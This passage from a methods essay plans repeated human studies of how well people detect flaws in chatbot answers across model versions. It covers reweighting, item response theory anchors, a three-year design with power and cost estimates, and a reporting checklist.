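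The team should decide in advance which old output to keep. *On the inclusion of non-concurrent controls in platform trials* (2025) shows that an early look at one treatment's results can bias the later estimate for another, even after a standard adjustment for time. Dropping some of the old output because the first results on it looked odd could cause a similar bias.

A concurrent comparison also fails if the old output no longer exists. One researcher in the study by Paskov and colleagues found that a model had started refusing more requests after an update, and that the earlier version was no longer available. Researchers therefore need to save the output itself, not just access to the model. Participants can also recognize old text by its dates or topics. If each person judges both models, one model's output may affect how they rate the other's. In Karpinska's study, workers rated GPT-2's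 stories lower when they saw a human story alongside. Assigning each person to a single model avoids this but takes more participants.

Studies of people who normally work with AI need a different comparison. *Cyborg evals*, a forum post, argues that human performance on software tasks in 2026 can't be compared with performance in 2024, because engineers have grown used to working with AI. It proposes comparing people who have the current generation of AI with people who have the next. Applied to code review, this would show whether a new assistant helps reviewers find more bugs from the same set, but not what they can find alone.

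### Adjusting the results afterwards

If researchers recorded participants' experience with AI, they can reweight a later round to match the mix of experience in an earlier one. In the first invented example, participants caught 61% of model B's flaws, with novices catching 40% and the others 75%. With the first round's mix of 80% novices, they would have caught 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 75 = 47%, which is 10 points below the 57% for model A. Reweighting recovers the true decline here because the example gives people with the same experience label the same ability in both rounds.

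Real labels are less dependable, because two samples with the same reported chatbot use can still differ in effort or in secret help. Deng and colleagues warn that demographic variables alone are unlikely to correct for attrition, and that very large weights make estimates unstable. If novices fell to 5% of a sample of 400, the 20 remaining would have to carry 80% of the total weight, and the whole sample would be about as informative as 31 equally weighted people.

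Item response theory, which test developers use to compare exams from different years, treats people and items separately. In its simplest form, the chance of a correct verdict is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

where θ is the person's ability and b is the item's difficulty. Researchers hold the difficulty of the anchors fixed, which puts every round on one scale. Suppose participants in the first round are right on 60% of the anchors and 60% of the new items, and participants in the second are right on 70% of the anchors and again 60% of the new items. Raw scores on the new items suggest that nothing has changed. If we treat everyone in a round as equally able, the anchors imply that ability rose by 0.44 on the log-odds scale, so the newer items must be 0.44 harder. The first round's participants would have been right on only about 49% of them.

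This linking works only if the anchors work the same way in each round. To check, researchers test whether each anchor is equally hard for people from different rounds who have similar overall scores. If 19 anchors became easier by about 0.4 and the twentieth by 1.5, the answer to the twentieth has probably leaked, and researchers should drop it. The check can't detect a change that affects every anchor equally. For example, if many more participants started pasting all the items into a chatbot, the model's estimate of human ability would rise even if people had not improved.

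Adjustment takes little work once the data exist, though it requires a longer questionnaire, and it can correct only for differences that the questionnaire and the anchors show. Randomly assigning people to old and new output also balances unmeasured differences.

### A plan for three yearly rounds

A team starting now could combine these designs in annual rounds from 2027 to 2029. Suppose participants look for factual errors in chatbot answers. Each year, the researchers collect 200 flawed and 200 sound answers from that year's leading model, using the same prompts and the same method of finding flaws. They also prepare 400 answers from a 2026 model and 400 anchors from several older models.

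Each participant judges six unscored practice answers and then 24 scored ones. Of the scored answers, eight come from this year's model, eight from last year's and eight from the anchors. Each source supplies equal numbers of flawed and sound answers, and the order is random. Loth and colleagues saw accuracy begin to fall at about 30 answers, which is the total here. No participant sees the same answer twice, and none learns the correct verdicts until the study ends.

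The table assumes that 60% of the people from each round return the following year.

| Round | New recruits | Returning from 2027 | Returning from 2028 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 400 | – | – | 400 |
| 2028 | 400 | 240 | – | 640 |
| 2029 | 400 | 144 | 240 | 784 |

The main result in each round is the difference between the detection rates for this year's and last year's flaws among new recruits. Its precision depends on the number of people, n, and the number of flaws from each model, J. Suppose a single verdict has the largest possible variance, 0.25, and each person judges four flaws from each model. Suppose also that the gap between the models varies between people with a standard deviation of 10 points, and that detection rates vary between flaws with a standard deviation of 20 points. Then

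SE² = (2 × 0.25/4 + 0.10²)/n + 2 × 0.20²/J

With 400 people and 200 flaws per model, the standard error is 2.7 points. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a threshold of p < 0.005 for new causal claims about AI. The true gap has to be about 3.65 standard errors, or 10 points, for a study to have an 80% chance of meeting that threshold. Recruiting more people would help only a little, because with 200 flaws per model the standard error would still be 2 points even with an unlimited number of people.

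New recruits in different rounds judge the same anchors, so differences between flaws mostly cancel when researchers compare the rounds. If ability varies between people with a standard deviation of 15 points, the plan could reliably find a change of about 7.5 points. It is much weaker at showing whether the gap between models differs between novices and frequent users. With 200 people in each group, that difference would have to exceed 13 points for the plan to find it reliably. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* likewise warns that tests of such interactions generally need about four times the sample.

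The plan supports three main comparisons.

| Comparison | What it estimates |
|---|---|
| This year's model against last year's, among new recruits in the same round | The gap between the models for today's participants |
| New recruits in successive rounds, on the same answers | The change in the people whom the study recruits |
| Returning members against new recruits in the same round, minus the returning members' first-round head start | The effect of having taken part before, plus any difference between the two years' recruits |

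Twelve flawed and twelve sound answers are too few to calculate each person's d' reliably, so a multilevel model that estimates everyone's sensitivity and criterion together would work better. The team should also keep its rules on chatbot use the same in every round. Researchers whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggested an "amnesty" after the task, when participants can admit to breaking such rules without penalty.

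The 1,824 sessions would take about 45 minutes each, so paying participants $15 an hour would cost about $20,500 before platform fees. Experts would need 500 hours to check 2,000 answers at 15 minutes each, which could easily cost more. The plan also can't include flaws that the experts fail to find, so it may miss the most important change if newer models make subtler mistakes.

Existing checklists cover parts of what such a study should report. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reports on AI models' chemical and biological abilities, asks how many people provided a human baseline, how they performed, and how their test differed from the AI's. Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues (2026), in *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science*, cover behavioral research that uses language models. The 33 guidelines in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled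 Trials in AI Evaluation* are the most detailed on participants, although nobody has yet tested whether following them improves research. They were designed for trials of access to AI, so a repeated detection study needs some additions. For every round, it should report:

- the exact model version, the prompts, the date of the output, and how the researchers found or planted each flaw and verified it
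- the platform, dates, pay, entry rules and instructions, with every change since the previous round
- how many people the researchers invited, and how many refused, started, dropped out, finished and returned, with a reason for each exclusion
- participants' expertise, use of AI and previous detection studies, from the same questions each time and before the task begins
- the rules on chatbot use, any blocks, and the results with and without people who admitted or probably used one
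- detection rates, false-alarm rates, sensitivity and criterion for each source of items, separately for new and returning participants, with intervals that allow for differences between both people and items
- the result for every anchor in every round, including any that the researchers dropped and why
- whether participants received feedback, and whether anyone has published the items or their answers
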